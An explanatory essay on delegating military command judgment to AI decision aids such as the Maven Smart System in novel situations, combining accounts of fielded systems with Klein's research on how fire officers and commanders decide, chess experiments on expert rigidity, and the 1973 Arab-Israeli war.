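# Delegating military command judgment to AI in situations nobody has trained for

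## What does it mean to delegate command judgment, and what makes a situation new?

Command judgment is deciding what a military situation means, what matters most in it, which risks to accept and what to do, with authority and responsibility for the result. Commanders have always had help from other people, such as scouts, intelligence officers and planners. Since the 1970s they have also used decision aids, software that gives them information, predictions, options or recommendations. In 2026 the United States and NATO use such software in headquarters at many levels, and it is now built largely on machine learning. Machine learning relies on past examples and commanders rely on experience, but wars keep producing conditions that neither covers. Whether a commander should delegate part of a decision to an AI in such conditions depends on which part it is and what is new about the situation.

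The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019), its manual on how commanders lead, treats command and control as one broad activity: "the exercise of authority and direction by a properly designated commander" over assigned forces. For some years, the Army had replaced that phrase with "mission command", its name for a style of leading that leaves subordinates room to decide. Colonel Rich Creed, the Army's doctrine director, explained in the U.S. Army's *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine* that it brought "command and control" back in 2019 because the idea was still fundamental to warfare.

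Command is both the authority to decide and the act of deciding. Control comes afterward, and means tracking what the force is doing, comparing it with what the commander wanted and correcting the difference. Staff officers support both by collecting reports, estimating what the enemy can do, working out fuel and ammunition, drafting plans and writing orders. Software that adds up fuel does staff work, and nobody would say that a general who uses it has delegated any command judgment. But staff work and command judgment overlap, because whoever chooses which ten of three hundred reports the general will read has already decided something about what matters.

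Delegation means letting another person or a machine make a decision, or a defined part of one, within stated limits. Under the Army's doctrine, a commander decides what to delegate by judging the subordinate's capabilities and experience, keeps certain decisions, and remains responsible for what follows. A captain with delegated authority answers to the colonel for how he uses it, but nobody can hold software accountable in this way. A colonel can judge a captain's "capabilities and experience" after a few months of working together, whereas judging those of software is a technical question about training data and test results.

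### The steps of a decision

Suppose a brigade holds the west bank of a river and its commander has orders to cross. The decision has at least six steps, and the commander could delegate any of them to an AI without delegating the rest.

1. Gather information. Drones, satellites and patrols watch the far bank. Software can choose where the drones look and which images reach a human being.
2. Interpret it. Vehicles are leaving the far bank. Software can fuse the reports and label the movement a withdrawal.
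3. Generate options. The brigade could cross tonight by the damaged bridge, cross tomorrow by a ford upstream, or shell the enemy's road and wait.
4. Recommend. Software can rank the bridge first because it is fastest.
5. Choose. Somebody, or something, settles on the bridge.
6. Carry out. Orders go to the units, and timings change as the crossing proceeds.

Now suppose that the commander keeps the choice and software does everything before it. The enemy has not withdrawn. The departing trucks are empty, and the tanks are under the trees. All three of the software's options are based on the enemy withdrawing, and the commander can approve one, reject one or ask for a fourth without testing whether it is. The commander signs every order, but no human has judged whether the enemy is withdrawing, and the crossing depends on that judgment.

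*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) maps decision aids onto the "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act), a model of decision making devised by the American colonel John Boyd. In the first two phases, the software analyses raw intelligence and combines scattered data into a coherent picture. It can then generate, evaluate and rank courses of action, or candidate plans for carrying out a mission. On this account, the software contributes to every phase except acting, regardless of who gives the order.

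Wood and colleagues also describe MetaConstellation, a Palantir product that can alert users when the data satisfy rules those users wrote in advance. This is a modest and sensible feature, but it won't alert them to a development for which nobody wrote a rule.

Generals have depended on other people's interpretations for centuries, and an intelligence officer can mistake empty trucks for a retreat as easily as a program can, so delegating interpretation is not wrong in itself. The difference is that the commander can ask the officer what else the trucks might mean, and he knows how often she has been wrong before. When one platform serves many headquarters, they may also all inherit the same mistake, whereas separate staffs would have made different ones. However, separate staffs working from incomplete information make many mistakes that a shared picture would have prevented.

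### What the United States and NATO have fielded

The Maven Smart System, which Palantir Technologies builds for the Pentagon, is the main American example. It combines object detection from drone video with satellite imagery, troop records, and logistics and supply data (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). The aim is a single operating picture that speeds up commanders' decisions. The Pentagon's AI chief counts "six, eight, ten" older analysis systems that Maven has replaced (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*).

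Use of the Maven Smart System grew quickly during the war with Iran. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, told a conference that it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). At the same conference, the department's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said that Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, which is roughly 340 a day, or one every four minutes. The figure does not show how much Maven contributed to any one strike. Many headquarters shared the work, and some of the targets may have been on lists for years, but it is still hard to see how commanders could have gone back to the raw evidence behind more than a fraction of them.

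The Marine Corps widened access to Maven on 1 October, when it began offering accounts to authorised personnel at every echelon of the commands it covers. The office that runs Maven has changed its name from the Chief Digital and AI Office to the Super Intelligence Office, following a presidential order on terminology. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that Stanley said existing programmes would continue uninterrupted, but that in late November Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who directs Maven. Commanders who rely on the system's interpretation have a practical reason to know who directs it, since someone has to be able to explain where that interpretation stops being reliable.

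According to the NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026), NATO's own version reached "full technical operational capability" on 22 June 2026 and is cleared to run on the alliance's classified network for both exercises and real missions. The system accepts AI models from different suppliers, including the French company Mistral AI and the American company Meta. According to Rozouvan's *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* (2026), its developers added more than 50 applications during 2025. Janes (2026) quotes a NATO admiral on the plan to put the system in all the alliance's operational headquarters.

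NATO's "technical" milestone means that the system meets its requirements, not that headquarters make better decisions with it. NATO tested it in an exercise, Steadfast Deterrence 2026, in which the software also automated the opposing force's responses. That must save a great deal of labour, but an automated opponent can surprise the players only as far as its designers and data allow.

In June 2026, the Pentagon went further with Agent Network, which uses AI agents, systems that pursue a goal over many steps and choose their own sources and tools. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and use what they find to give commanders options "within seconds". The department states that the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets"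 and that commanders stay in charge of every decision. In terms of the river crossing example, the Pentagon leaves the choice to a person and gives the agents much of the work of gathering information, interpreting it and generating options. The assurance that commanders stay in charge of every decision is accurate if "decision" means only the final choice.

The department also promises rigorous testing and oversight. This may be difficult across the Pentagon, where many offices are now building agents. A defence intelligence security official not directly involved in Agent Network told Defense One that tracking how every agent performs is a major challenge (*Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*).

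### Four ways for a situation to be new

A situation is new, as the term is used here, if it differs from past experience or training data in a way that changes which decision is right. No battle exactly repeats an earlier one, so counting every difference would make the term useless. An ordinary ambush in an unfamiliar village, for example, is not new. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, similarly advises commanders that AI systems are prone to fail in settings that differ *meaningfully* from their training data.

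Novelty is also different from uncertainty. CSET describes what the enemy will do as irreducibly uncertain, and it stays uncertain even in the most familiar situations. A commander who has seen fifty river defences may know that the enemy counterattacks in about half of them, and can plan for either outcome. In a new situation, those fifty defences may no longer be a guide.

Sometimes every element of a situation is familiar and only the combination is new. The Army's manual lists things that go wrong: the enemy behaves unexpectedly, a route becomes impassable, or units use up supplies faster than planned. Each has a standard remedy. A brigade would take a longer route around a blocked road but a shorter one if it were low on fuel, so it cannot simply combine the two remedies when both problems occur on the same night. According to the manual, "unforeseeable combinations of variables" are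 to be expected in all operations. In these situations, a commander may have the right facts and interpret them soundly, but the options may still fail.

Most people imagine an unprecedented situation as one involving a new weapon or tactic. Suppose a unit has learned to stop drones by jamming their radio links, and then meets drones steered through a long fibre-optic cable, which jamming doesn't affect. The unit can at least notice this kind of novelty, because the weapon or tactic looks odd or the usual defence visibly fails, often with losses.

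A change in what signs mean gives no such warning. Suppose an enemy battalion has for months gone silent on the radio a day before pulling back. If it starts using couriers, silence no longer means anything. Or the enemy may learn that its opponents watch for silence and go quiet before an attack. In both cases, the staff and the software have seen every reading on the screen many times. The trucks leaving the river bank are another example. CSET lists deception among the causes of skewed data, and a capable enemy will look for the signs its opponent relies on. This change also differs mathematically from unfamiliar inputs.

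A situation can also become new because the commander's purpose or constraints change, even if the enemy and the ground stay the same. Suppose a brigade plans on Monday to destroy a bridge, but after ceasefire talks on Tuesday the bridge is the only way out for 20,000 civilians. Battlefield sensors won't register this change, so someone has to give the software the new purpose in a form that alters how it ranks the options. Until then, it will keep recommending good ways to destroy the bridge. People may not fully control the purpose either, because AI can also shape how they interpret their purposes in the first place and which alternatives they consider, as the strategic theorist M.L.R. Smith argues in *Strategy and AI, Part I* (Military Strategy Magazine, 2026).

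Real cases mix these kinds of novelty. A new weapon, for example, usually changes what some signs mean and may lead a government to change the rules for its use.

### New to whom?

A situation can be new to the commander, to the AI, to both or to neither. The table gives an imagined case of each.

| | Familiar to the AI | New to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar to the commander** | Tanks advance by road on a defended bridge, as in many exercises and past battles. | The enemy carries ammunition forward by donkey. The commander saw this on an earlier tour; the developers trained the model on trucks. |
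| **New to the commander** | An officer who has fought only guerrillas faces massed drone attacks, of which the model's training data hold thousands of examples. | Hundreds of driverless cars roll towards a checkpoint. Some may carry explosives and others families. |

What counts as "familiar to the AI" depends on the system. Wood and colleagues object to discussing military "AI" as if it were one thing, because different systems have different weaknesses. For a model that finds vehicles in drone video, developers can check what the training images contained. A large language model has absorbed accounts of many wars, so sieges and ruses are familiar to it in some sense. But text about ruses is not the same as data for predicting whether a particular ruse will work, and CSET points out that combat data are scarce. A platform such as Maven can hold both kinds of model, so its screen may show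 reliable and unreliable outputs side by side.

The software has the most to offer when a situation is new only to the commander, provided the commander can tell that this is the case. A situation that is new only to the AI is easy to miss, because the commander's knowledge helps only if the evidence reaches the commander, and delegating the interpretation can prevent that. In the donkey example, the commander would recognise a supply column at once, but the model finds no trucks, so the operating picture shows a quiet sector with no resupply. Nothing about that picture prompts the commander to ask for the video, so the commander never sees the donkeys. A commander who still makes the final choice, and feels in charge because of it, has no particular reason to notice that evidence is missing.

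The driverless cars are harder still, because neither the model nor the commander can correct the other. The model might label them as civilian traffic, since nearly all the columns of cars in its data were civilian traffic. The commander might see refugees for much the same reason. If they agreed, it would feel like confirmation, although neither has any past experience of such an event. If they disagree, the commander has no record of similar cases to help decide which of them to believe. The usual safeguard is to hand the decision back to a person, but that person has never seen such a thing either. How much that helps depends on what experienced people can do when they recognise nothing.

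## How do experienced commanders decide in situations they have not met before?

The best evidence on how commanders cope with unfamiliar situations comes from naturalistic decision making, the study of how experienced people decide in real settings under time pressure, uncertainty and high stakes. The field grew out of the U.S. Army's disappointment with laboratory research, in which people without relevant experience chose between options written by an experimenter. According to *Making Decisions in Natural Environments* (Klein, 1997), attempts to base training and decision aids on that research had poor results, and in 1985 the Army's research institute began paying for field studies instead. The psychologist Gary Klein used some of this money to study fire officers, who command crews and risk lives as army officers do, but can be studied at work in peacetime.

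### Interviews with fire officers

The first fire chief Klein met said he didn't make decisions, so the interview would be short. He said he followed protocol, but nobody had written the protocol down. The story comes from *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)*, published by ShadowBox Training, a company Klein founded.

*Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making* (Klein and MacGregor, 1988) describes the critical decision method, which Klein's team developed to study decisions that people hardly notice making. The interviewer and the officer choose a recent, unusual incident, preferably one that a less experienced officer might have handled badly. The officer tells the whole story with as few interruptions as possible. The two of them then rebuild the events on a timeline, usually with a sketch map, and go back over it. The interviewer looks for moments when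 the officer's understanding of the situation changed or when the officer could have acted differently, and asks what the officer was seeing, hearing and trying to achieve at each. Interviewers in the fire studies avoided simply asking "why" because it leads people to speculate about their own motives.

*Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) covers 32 incidents described by 26 fire officers with an average of 23 years' experience. At 127 of the 156 decision points, about four in five, the officers recognised a type of situation and knew what to do about it. They compared options at fewer than 12% of the decision points. The researchers had expected them to narrow each decision down to two options and compare those, an idea the researchers considered radical. Most decisions took less than a minute.

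These percentages depend on what counts as a decision. The researchers counted any moment when they could identify at least two possible actions, even if they had to suggest one themselves or ask what a foolish novice might have tried. If they had counted only the moments the officers experienced as choices, comparing options would have looked much more common.

The interviews have other weaknesses. The team studied how officers decided and did not score the decisions as right or wrong. Four of the incidents had happened more than five years earlier, and the outcome may have influenced an officer's memory of a thirty-second decision. An officer who had cleared a house on a hunch that it would collapse, and was wrong, would probably have chosen to describe a different incident. Klein and colleagues acknowledged the limits of such data and offered the interviews as a source of hypotheses, not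 as firm evidence for their model.

### The recognition-primed decision

The interviews led to the recognition-primed decision model, in which a commander decides by recognising a familiar type of situation and mentally testing the first workable action. In one case, a commander arrived at a four-storey apartment building and saw no smoke from the front. He went down to the basement, found the laundry chute on fire, and recognised it as a vertical-shaft fire that had only just started.

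Recognition gave him four things at once. He knew which cues mattered, above all how far up the chute the flames had climbed. He had a plausible goal of putting the fire out before it spread. He expected that his crews could get above it in time. And he knew the typical action was to send them upstairs with hoses to attack the fire from above.

He did not need to remember a particular earlier fire. The researchers asked officers about this and found only three decisions that rested on a specific past case. In one, an officer moved a crowd back because he remembered a billboard falling from another building. In the other cases, the officers had attended so many fires that the individual ones had merged into types.

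The commander's expectation also helped him check his reading of the fire. His crews reported that the flames had already passed the second floor, and when he walked back to the front he saw smoke under the eaves. He concluded that the fire had run up the chute and along the top corridor. He called for a second unit and told his crews to stop fighting the fire and search the rooms. Everyone got out, though the fire gutted the building.

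Klein describes three variants of the model. In a simple match, which is probably the most common, the commander recognises the situation and carries out the typical action. In the second variant, the situation is unclear, so the commander must first diagnose it, often by building a story that explains the separate pieces of information. In the third, the commander understands the situation but doubts the action, and tests it by imagining it being carried out. If this reveals a problem, the commander changes the action or moves on to the next most typical one. The commander takes the first option that seems good enough rather than looking for the best, a strategy the economist Herbert Simon called "satisficing".

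The third variant matters most when the situation is partly new. In one rescue, a semi-conscious woman was hanging face down from the supports of a sign beneath a highway overpass. The officer in charge first thought of the standard harness, but it fastens from the front, and he could see that turning her over would endanger her and his crew. A second standard device had the same problem, and he could not think of a simple way to adapt it. Then he thought of the belts that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders. Those belts fasten from behind. He considered four options, one after another, in less than a minute.

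The belt was a clever idea, but it was made to fit over a firefighter's heavy coat, and the woman slipped through it and fell into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. The officer realised only afterwards that he could have secured her with a rope. He had imagined the harness correctly, as tests the next day confirmed, because he knew how a harness behaves on a body. He had never seen a ladder belt used in this way, so he did not foresee that it would be too loose. Commanders' experience limits how reliably they can test a new action in their imagination.

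### Evidence from military command

Klein's group later studied people in other occupations, including tank platoon leaders. The figures below come from *Decision Making in Action* (Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, 1993), the book that followed the field's first conference.

| Decision makers | Decision points | Share made by recognition |
|---|---|---|
| City fire commanders, first study | 156 | 80% |
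| Expert fire commanders, second study | 48 | 58% |
| Novice fire commanders, second study | 33 | 46% |
| Forest fire commanders | 110 | 51% |
| Tank platoon leaders | 55 | 42% |
| Design engineers | 51 | 60% |

The tank platoon leaders were cadets in their first ten days of training, so their low figure fits the idea that recognition depends on experience. The first fire study counted every decision in an incident, including trivial ones. The second counted only non-routine decisions, and the experts' share of decisions made by recognition fell from 80% to 58%. The coding was strict, since any sign that an officer had contrasted two options counted against recognition. Even so, experienced people seem to compare options much more often when decisions are hard than the famous 12% suggests.

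Naval officers compared options least of all. Kaempf and colleagues studied how commanding officers and tactical action officers on the U.S. Navy's Aegis cruisers, ships built around an air-defence system, handled real incidents of possible air attack. According to Klein, the officers compared options less than 5% of the time. They spent most of their effort working out what they were looking at. In a related analysis of such command teams, Kaempf and two co-authors classed 87% of the steps in assessing a situation as matching events to something seen before, and 12% as building a new explanation for them.

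In Britain, Pascual and Henderson studied command staff in controlled simulations for the Defence Research Agency. Klein lists their exercises with experienced army officers as one of several studies in which people rarely chose by listing options and scoring them. In simulations, researchers can watch decisions being made instead of relying on memories that may be faulty.

None of these findings shows that the officers decided well. As Klein explains, researchers in this field often study tasks with no agreed right answer, so they treat the experts' own strategies as the standard. This makes it hard to discover that an expert is wrong.

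Klein's group asked 16 skilled chess players for the first move that came to mind in each of four difficult positions. Grandmasters had judged 20 of the 124 legal moves acceptable, so a player choosing at random would have picked an acceptable one about 16% of the time. Of the players' 64 first ideas, 41 (64%) were acceptable. This is good evidence that experience improves the first option a person thinks of. But more than a third of the first ideas were poor, even though chess players can see the whole board and the rules never change.

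Armed forces adopted the model quickly, partly because it matched what officers already did. In the early 1980s, the U.S. Marine Corps taught new lieutenants to generate three courses of action, rate each against a list of criteria and choose the highest-scoring one. John Schmitt recalls in *RPD*, a memoir, that nobody he served with worked this way. A major once told him that staffs produced the three options by putting the plan they wanted in the middle, adding its near opposite and making the third one absurd. On that occasion the battalion commander chose the absurd plan, thinking it would surprise the enemy, and the exercise went badly.

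Schmitt read an article by Klein in 1990 and recognised his own experience in it. When he wrote the Marine Corps' manual on command and control in 1996, he included Klein's model under the name "intuitive decision making" because he thought Klein's term would put Marines off. The U.S. Army also adopted parts of the research but kept its formal planning procedure. Such a procedure is useful because a staff of dozens needs a shared routine, and Klein himself recommends comparing options when there is time and the decision makers lack experience or must justify their choice to others. Most of the committee that wrote the National Academies' *Improving the Decision Making Abilities of Small Unit Leaders* (2012) concluded that no single theory could account for the decisions such leaders face, but the report includes a dissent.

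### When an expectation fails

Even when a commander does not recognise a situation, experience can help them notice that something is wrong. In another of the fire cases, an officer led his crew into a burning house and sprayed water at what seemed to be the source of the fire, at the back. The water had less effect than it should have, and the house was getting very hot yet was strangely quiet. The officer had no idea what was happening, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The source of the fire was in the basement.

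The officer put it down to a sixth sense. Klein and colleagues think he reacted to a mismatch between the heat, the noise and the effect of the water, which in his experience go together. He could tell that something was wrong, but not what. That was enough to act on because leaving the house was a sensible response to almost anything that might have been wrong. A commander halfway across a river may have no response that would make sense whatever the problem was.

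People usually also try to work out what is going on, which researchers call sensemaking. Klein and several colleagues later developed the data/frame theory to explain it. A frame is an explanation that connects the facts, such as a story, a map or a diagnosis. A few striking facts suggest a frame, and the frame then affects which other facts a person looks for and treats as relevant. In the river crossing described earlier, trucks leaving the far bank suggest a withdrawal. A commander with this frame will look for abandoned positions and may pay little attention to the woods.

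Suppose a patrol then hears tank engines under the trees. The commander can keep the frame by attributing the engines to something that fits it, perhaps a rearguard. This is often reasonable, since battlefield reports contain many errors and a commander who changed plans at each one would never complete an operation. Or the commander can question the frame by comparing it with another, such as a trap, and asking which better explains both the trucks and the engines. If neither explains them well, the commander has to look for a third.

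*Aviation Decision Making and Situation Awareness Study* (Roth, Klein and Ernst, 2021) describes an army aviation mission commander who was flying a small team of soldiers to a house to capture a man. Three minutes away, he saw a wall around the house that had not appeared in the imagery. The standard procedure was to land outside, where there was plenty of room. But the soldiers had no ladders, and getting over the wall or through the gate would give the man time to react. The commander knew the mission's purpose, so he could see that landing where it was safe for the helicopter might defeat that purpose.

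Building a story to explain events can also mislead a commander. *Decision Making in Action* discusses an Israeli general who had to decide how to respond to a Libyan airliner in 1973. He was willing to believe that it had strayed off course until it appeared to prepare to land and then fled west. He tried and failed to think of an innocent reason for this, so he concluded that the flight was hostile. Israeli fighters forced it down. The crew had lost their way, and more than a hundred people died. In a new situation, failing to think of an innocent explanation is weak evidence that none exists, because the true explanation may be one that nobody has had reason to consider.

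Commanders often have to act before they have settled on an explanation. In 1997, the psychologists Raanan Lipshitz and Orna Strauss analysed 102 first-person accounts of decisions under uncertainty and found five tactics. A commander at the river could reduce the uncertainty by sending another patrol, assume that the enemy is withdrawing and plan on that basis until something contradicts it, or weigh the pros and cons of the bridge and the ford. The fourth tactic, forestalling, means preparing for the worst, for example by holding back a reserve. The fifth is to suppress the uncertainty by ignoring it or taking a gamble.

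Lipshitz and Strauss found that the tactic depended on the kind of uncertainty. People who did not understand the situation mostly tried to find out more, and those who lacked particular facts mostly made assumptions. When two options looked about equally good, people weighed them against each other. These findings also come from people's own reports, so they show which tactics people remember using, not which ones work. Lipshitz had already written about the subject in *Decision Making in Action*. *Taking Stock of Naturalistic Decision Making*, his 2001 review with Klein and others, lists coping with uncertainty among the field's five main contributions.

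Commanders can learn about a situation by acting. Lipshitz credits the researcher Terry Connolly with comparing felling a tree, which has to be right the first time, to trimming a hedge, where each cut shows where the next should go. A commander who sends one company over the ford, with orders to come back if it meets tanks, is taking the second approach. The company may gain a foothold, and what happens to it will help show whether the enemy has left. But the probe takes time, may get soldiers killed, and shows the enemy where the crossing will be.

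Lipshitz reviewed nine models of how people decide in realistic settings, including Klein's, and found that none explicitly dealt with deliberately falsified information. This gap matters a great deal in war because commanders, unlike fire chiefs reading smoke, may face an enemy who is trying to mislead them. In the same book as Lipshitz's review, Klein warns that relying on recognition to predict an enemy's next move can lead to tunnel vision and self-deception, because the commander needs to consider the worst thing the enemy could do as well as the typical one.

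### When almost nothing is familiar

One of the original fire incidents was new in nearly every respect. In midwinter, with a wind chill of 40 below zero, a storage tank ruptured at an oil pumping station and sent up a wall of flame more than 50 feet high. Departments from six small towns arrived to find no water on site, very little foam and no agreed commander. Most of the firefighters wore masks against the cold, so they couldn't easily tell who was in charge. One officer later said that "our heads were like stone".

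Klein and colleagues write that the fire reduced the chiefs to the level of novices. Of the 22 decisions the researchers examined, the chiefs made ten by recognition, compared options in eight and had to invent an option in four. The chiefs argued at length and tried spraying foam from a ladder truck, but the wind broke it up. On the third day they stopped to plan.

The chiefs still did several things well. They moved nearby residents out and blocked a ditch carrying burning oil towards a chemical plant, with salt and gravel that a volunteer happened to have in his truck. They also refused to send anyone up the side of a full tank, although at least one of them had put out a similar fire that way years before. Nobody was seriously hurt. They could no longer rely on their experience to put the fire out, but it still helped them stop it spreading and keep people alive.

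The chiefs needed outside help to contain the fire, which took a week. The first specialists, from an oil company, boasted, quarrelled with the chiefs and failed. Two men from another firm then looked the site over and knew at once what equipment they needed and where to get it. They had experience with this kind of fire, which the chiefs lacked. The chiefs had time to find them because the fire burned slowly, but a commander under attack cannot count on having that time.

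ShadowBox Training's primer excludes this fire as untypical and of little relevance to training, which raises the share of recognition decisions to 117 out of 134. That may be fair for a trainer, but the fire is the study's most relevant case for a commander facing something new. There are few others like it, partly because Klein and MacGregor focused their interviews on non-routine events, where they thought expertise was easiest to see, and left novel events to basic research. The field therefore has much more evidence about difficult versions of familiar problems than about unfamiliar ones.

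A later paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), helps to explain what went wrong for the chiefs. Klein wrote it with Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for his work on the errors of intuition, to find out where they disagreed. They agreed that people can trust a skilled intuition under two conditions. The environment must contain cues that have a stable connection with what happens next, and the person must have had a chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Firefighting usually meets both conditions, whereas long-range political forecasting does not. An uncertain environment can still meet them. Kahneman and Klein give poker and warfare as examples, because good moves in both improve the odds even though they often fail.

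A new situation can break both conditions. Once the enemy battalion in the earlier example starts using couriers, radio silence is no longer a regular cue that it is withdrawing. Nobody has had a chance to learn what silence means now, and the commander has spent months learning the old meaning. When drones steered by fibre-optic cable first appear, only the second condition fails. The drones behave in regular ways and have regular weaknesses, which a unit can learn if it survives a few weeks of attacks. How long a situation remains new therefore depends partly on how quickly the commander finds out whether each decision worked.

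A commander's confidence is a poor guide to which kind of situation this is. Kahneman and Klein point out that people can feel sure of a judgment because the story behind it is coherent, whether or not the cues are any good. A commander who has learned what radio silence means will feel as sure of it the day after the meaning changes as the day before. A mismatch between what the commander expects and what happens can still help, as it did when it saved the crew above the burning basement.

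That officer felt the heat and noticed the quiet himself. A brigade commander receives most cues through a staff and, increasingly, through software. Shattuck and Lewis Miller observe that naturalistic research has concentrated on people and has not emphasised the technology they work with. In 1988, Klein and colleagues did predict that people under time pressure would either ignore decision aids that supplied options or decide worse with them, and that aids which helped people understand the situation would improve their decisions. They had tested neither part, and they were writing before software could do much of the interpreting itself.

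## When do experienced commanders misread a new situation, and can training help?

Klein's fire officers usually took the first action that seemed good enough. This is fast, and it rarely does much harm in a familiar fire. But once experienced people have a workable answer in mind, they find it harder to see a better one. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, and the best measurements of it in experts come from chess.

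### How a good answer hides a better one

In *Inflexibility of experts*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) showed strong chess players a position with two ways to win. One was the smothered mate, a queen sacrifice that every young player learns, and it took five moves. The other was less well known but took three. The researchers gave the players unlimited time and told them to find the shortest win.

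All six Grandmasters found the three-move win, as did three of the six International Masters and two of the 11 Masters. None of the 11 Candidate Masters, the lowest of the four ranks, found it. The researchers then moved one bishop, which ruled out the smothered mate, and showed the new position to everyone who had failed. This time they all found the three-move win, so they had not lacked the knowledge to solve the first problem.

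To measure the effect, the researchers gave the second position to weaker club players. Candidate Masters are about three standard deviations above the average rated player, who would normally have no chance against them. With the smothered mate available, Candidate Masters did no better than average players did without it. A second experiment used more ordinary positions and asked for the best move. Success rates were higher, at 92% for International Masters and Grandmasters, 69% for Masters and 35% for Candidate Masters, but the familiar move again lowered their performance by about three standard deviations of skill.

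The players who failed had looked for something better, and spent about as long searching as those who succeeded, typically less than ten seconds in the first experiment. In *The mechanism of the einstellung (set) effect* (2010), the same researchers tracked players' eyes and found that the first idea kept drawing their attention to information that fitted it, even when they believed they were looking for alternatives. So the commander at the river could honestly reconsider the supposed withdrawal and still miss the evidence against it.

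Experts also underestimate the effect. Bilalić and colleagues showed both solutions to 12 other strong players, who predicted that 59% of Candidate Masters would find the shorter win. One said that "no Master would miss" it.

In a third experiment, the familiar idea was a reason to reject a plan. Twelve specialists in one chess opening all knew a standard plan and knew that it fails when a certain bishop is on a certain square. The researchers gave them a position with the bishop on that square but with other changes that made the plan good again. Four of the five Grandmasters found it, and none of the other seven players did. Most had thought of the plan and dismissed it. Armies collect rules like this after every war, and an officer who learned one from a bad experience may be slow to notice that it no longer applies.

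The strongest chess players were the least affected, so the result doesn't show that experience makes people rigid. But a Grandmaster has played thousands of serious games, while few generals have fought more than a handful of campaigns. In this respect, most commanders are probably closer to the Candidate Masters.

The chess problems also differ from war in that the familiar answer still won. In a later eye-tracking experiment, the familiar move was sometimes a blunder, and all the experts avoided it in those cases. They could see the flaw by looking a few moves ahead, whereas a commander often can't see what is wrong with a familiar action until after trying it.

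Stress makes commanders more likely to misread a new situation because it narrows their attention. The psychologist J. A. Easterbrook reviewed the early experiments in 1959 and concluded that people use fewer cues as they become more aroused. In 1971, Gershon Weltman and two colleagues put volunteers in a pressure chamber and pretended to raise the pressure to that of 60 feet under water. The volunteers did as well as a control group at the task in front of them, but missed more of the lights at the edge of their vision. Narrow attention is useful when a person is focused on the task that matters, but in a new situation the important sign may be outside that focus. US Navy investigators thought that stress and fixation on the task had contributed to the cruiser USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

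### The missiles of October 1973

On 6 October 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. Egyptian infantry crossed the Suez Canal with large numbers of the Sagger, a Soviet anti-tank missile with a range of about three kilometres. The operator used a joystick to steer the missile through a wire that unreeled behind it. The infantry also had rocket-propelled grenades for closer targets.

Israeli intelligence had described the Sagger anti-tank missile before the 1973 war, and some Israeli soldiers had already come under fire from it. In 1973, however, Egypt used many more of the missiles, and its infantry held their ground. Israeli tanks had routed Egyptian infantry in 1967 by charging them, and the army had since invested in tanks while neglecting the infantry and artillery that would normally protect the tanks. Its commanders assumed that a fast armoured attack would break infantry again.

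On the first day, tanks attacked the crossing points in small groups, with little support. The division holding the canal lost well over half of its roughly 280 tanks within a day. On 8 October, a fresh division of reservists attacked in much the same way and failed. General Shmuel Gonen, who commanded the front, concluded from early reports that the attack was succeeding and sent another division away from the battle. He had to call it back that afternoon.

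Tank crews adapted first. A Sagger missile took around 25 seconds to reach its maximum range, and its operator had to guide it all the way. Crews began posting lookouts for the launch. When a lookout shouted a warning, some tanks moved off or backed into cover while others fired at the launch point to kill the operator or spoil his aim. Survivors of the first battles taught these methods to arriving reservists, and the methods spread within days, faster than any headquarters could have written them into doctrine.

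On 14 October, when Egyptian tanks attacked eastward, the Israelis destroyed more than 200 of them and lost a few dozen at most. It is hard to tell how much the new methods contributed, because the Egyptians were now attacking in the open. The Sagger missile's role in the early Israeli losses is also easy to overstate, since rocket grenades and tank guns caused many of them.

The Israeli air force knew that Soviet-made anti-aircraft missiles covered both the Egyptian and Syrian fronts, and it planned to destroy them before doing anything else. It expected to have warning and about two days to do this. On the morning of 7 October 1973, it had started attacking the Egyptian batteries when Syrian tanks threatened to break through on the Golan Heights, so it broke off and went north. There it attacked the Syrian batteries using out-of-date photographs, and many of the batteries had moved. It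 lost six Phantom jets and destroyed one battery. Israel's jamming equipment also did not work against the SA-6, a mobile missile that Israel had not faced before.

Pilots changed their tactics, but on the Egyptian front the army did the most to reduce the missile threat. Israeli troops crossed the canal on the night of 15 October and destroyed missile batteries on the far side, which opened a gap for the aircraft. Israel lost about 100 aircraft in a war of less than three weeks. The air force spent years afterwards working out how to defeat missile batteries, and in June 1982 it destroyed most of the Syrian batteries in Lebanon's Beqaa Valley in an afternoon without losing a plane.

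Tank crews had two advantages over the air force. They saw at once whether a tactic worked, while a pilot who survived a mission could not easily tell whether his manoeuvre had saved him. Such feedback is one of the conditions for learning that Kahneman and Klein describe. The crews' solution also needed no new equipment, whereas the air force needed jammers, which pilots could not improvise.

The early defeat had other causes besides the new weapons. Historians have long debated whether to blame the lack of warning or poor preparation for war. *Strategic surprise or fundamental flaws* examines how badly Israel had deployed its forces when the shooting began and links this to the lack of warning. If the tanks had been better placed, their crews would have faced the same missiles, but in larger groups and with more time to learn.

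### Why some armies recover faster

Colonel Meir Finkel of the Israeli army made the war one of his main examples. *On Flexibility* (Finkel, 2011) argues that armies rely too much on intelligence and on predicting the next battlefield. According to a summary in Israel Defense, also titled *On Flexibility*, he believes that long efforts to prevent surprise this way have generally failed, and have even made it more likely. An army that has prepared thoroughly for one kind of war has more to undo when it faces another. Finkel therefore wants armies to prepare to recover quickly from surprises they have failed to predict.

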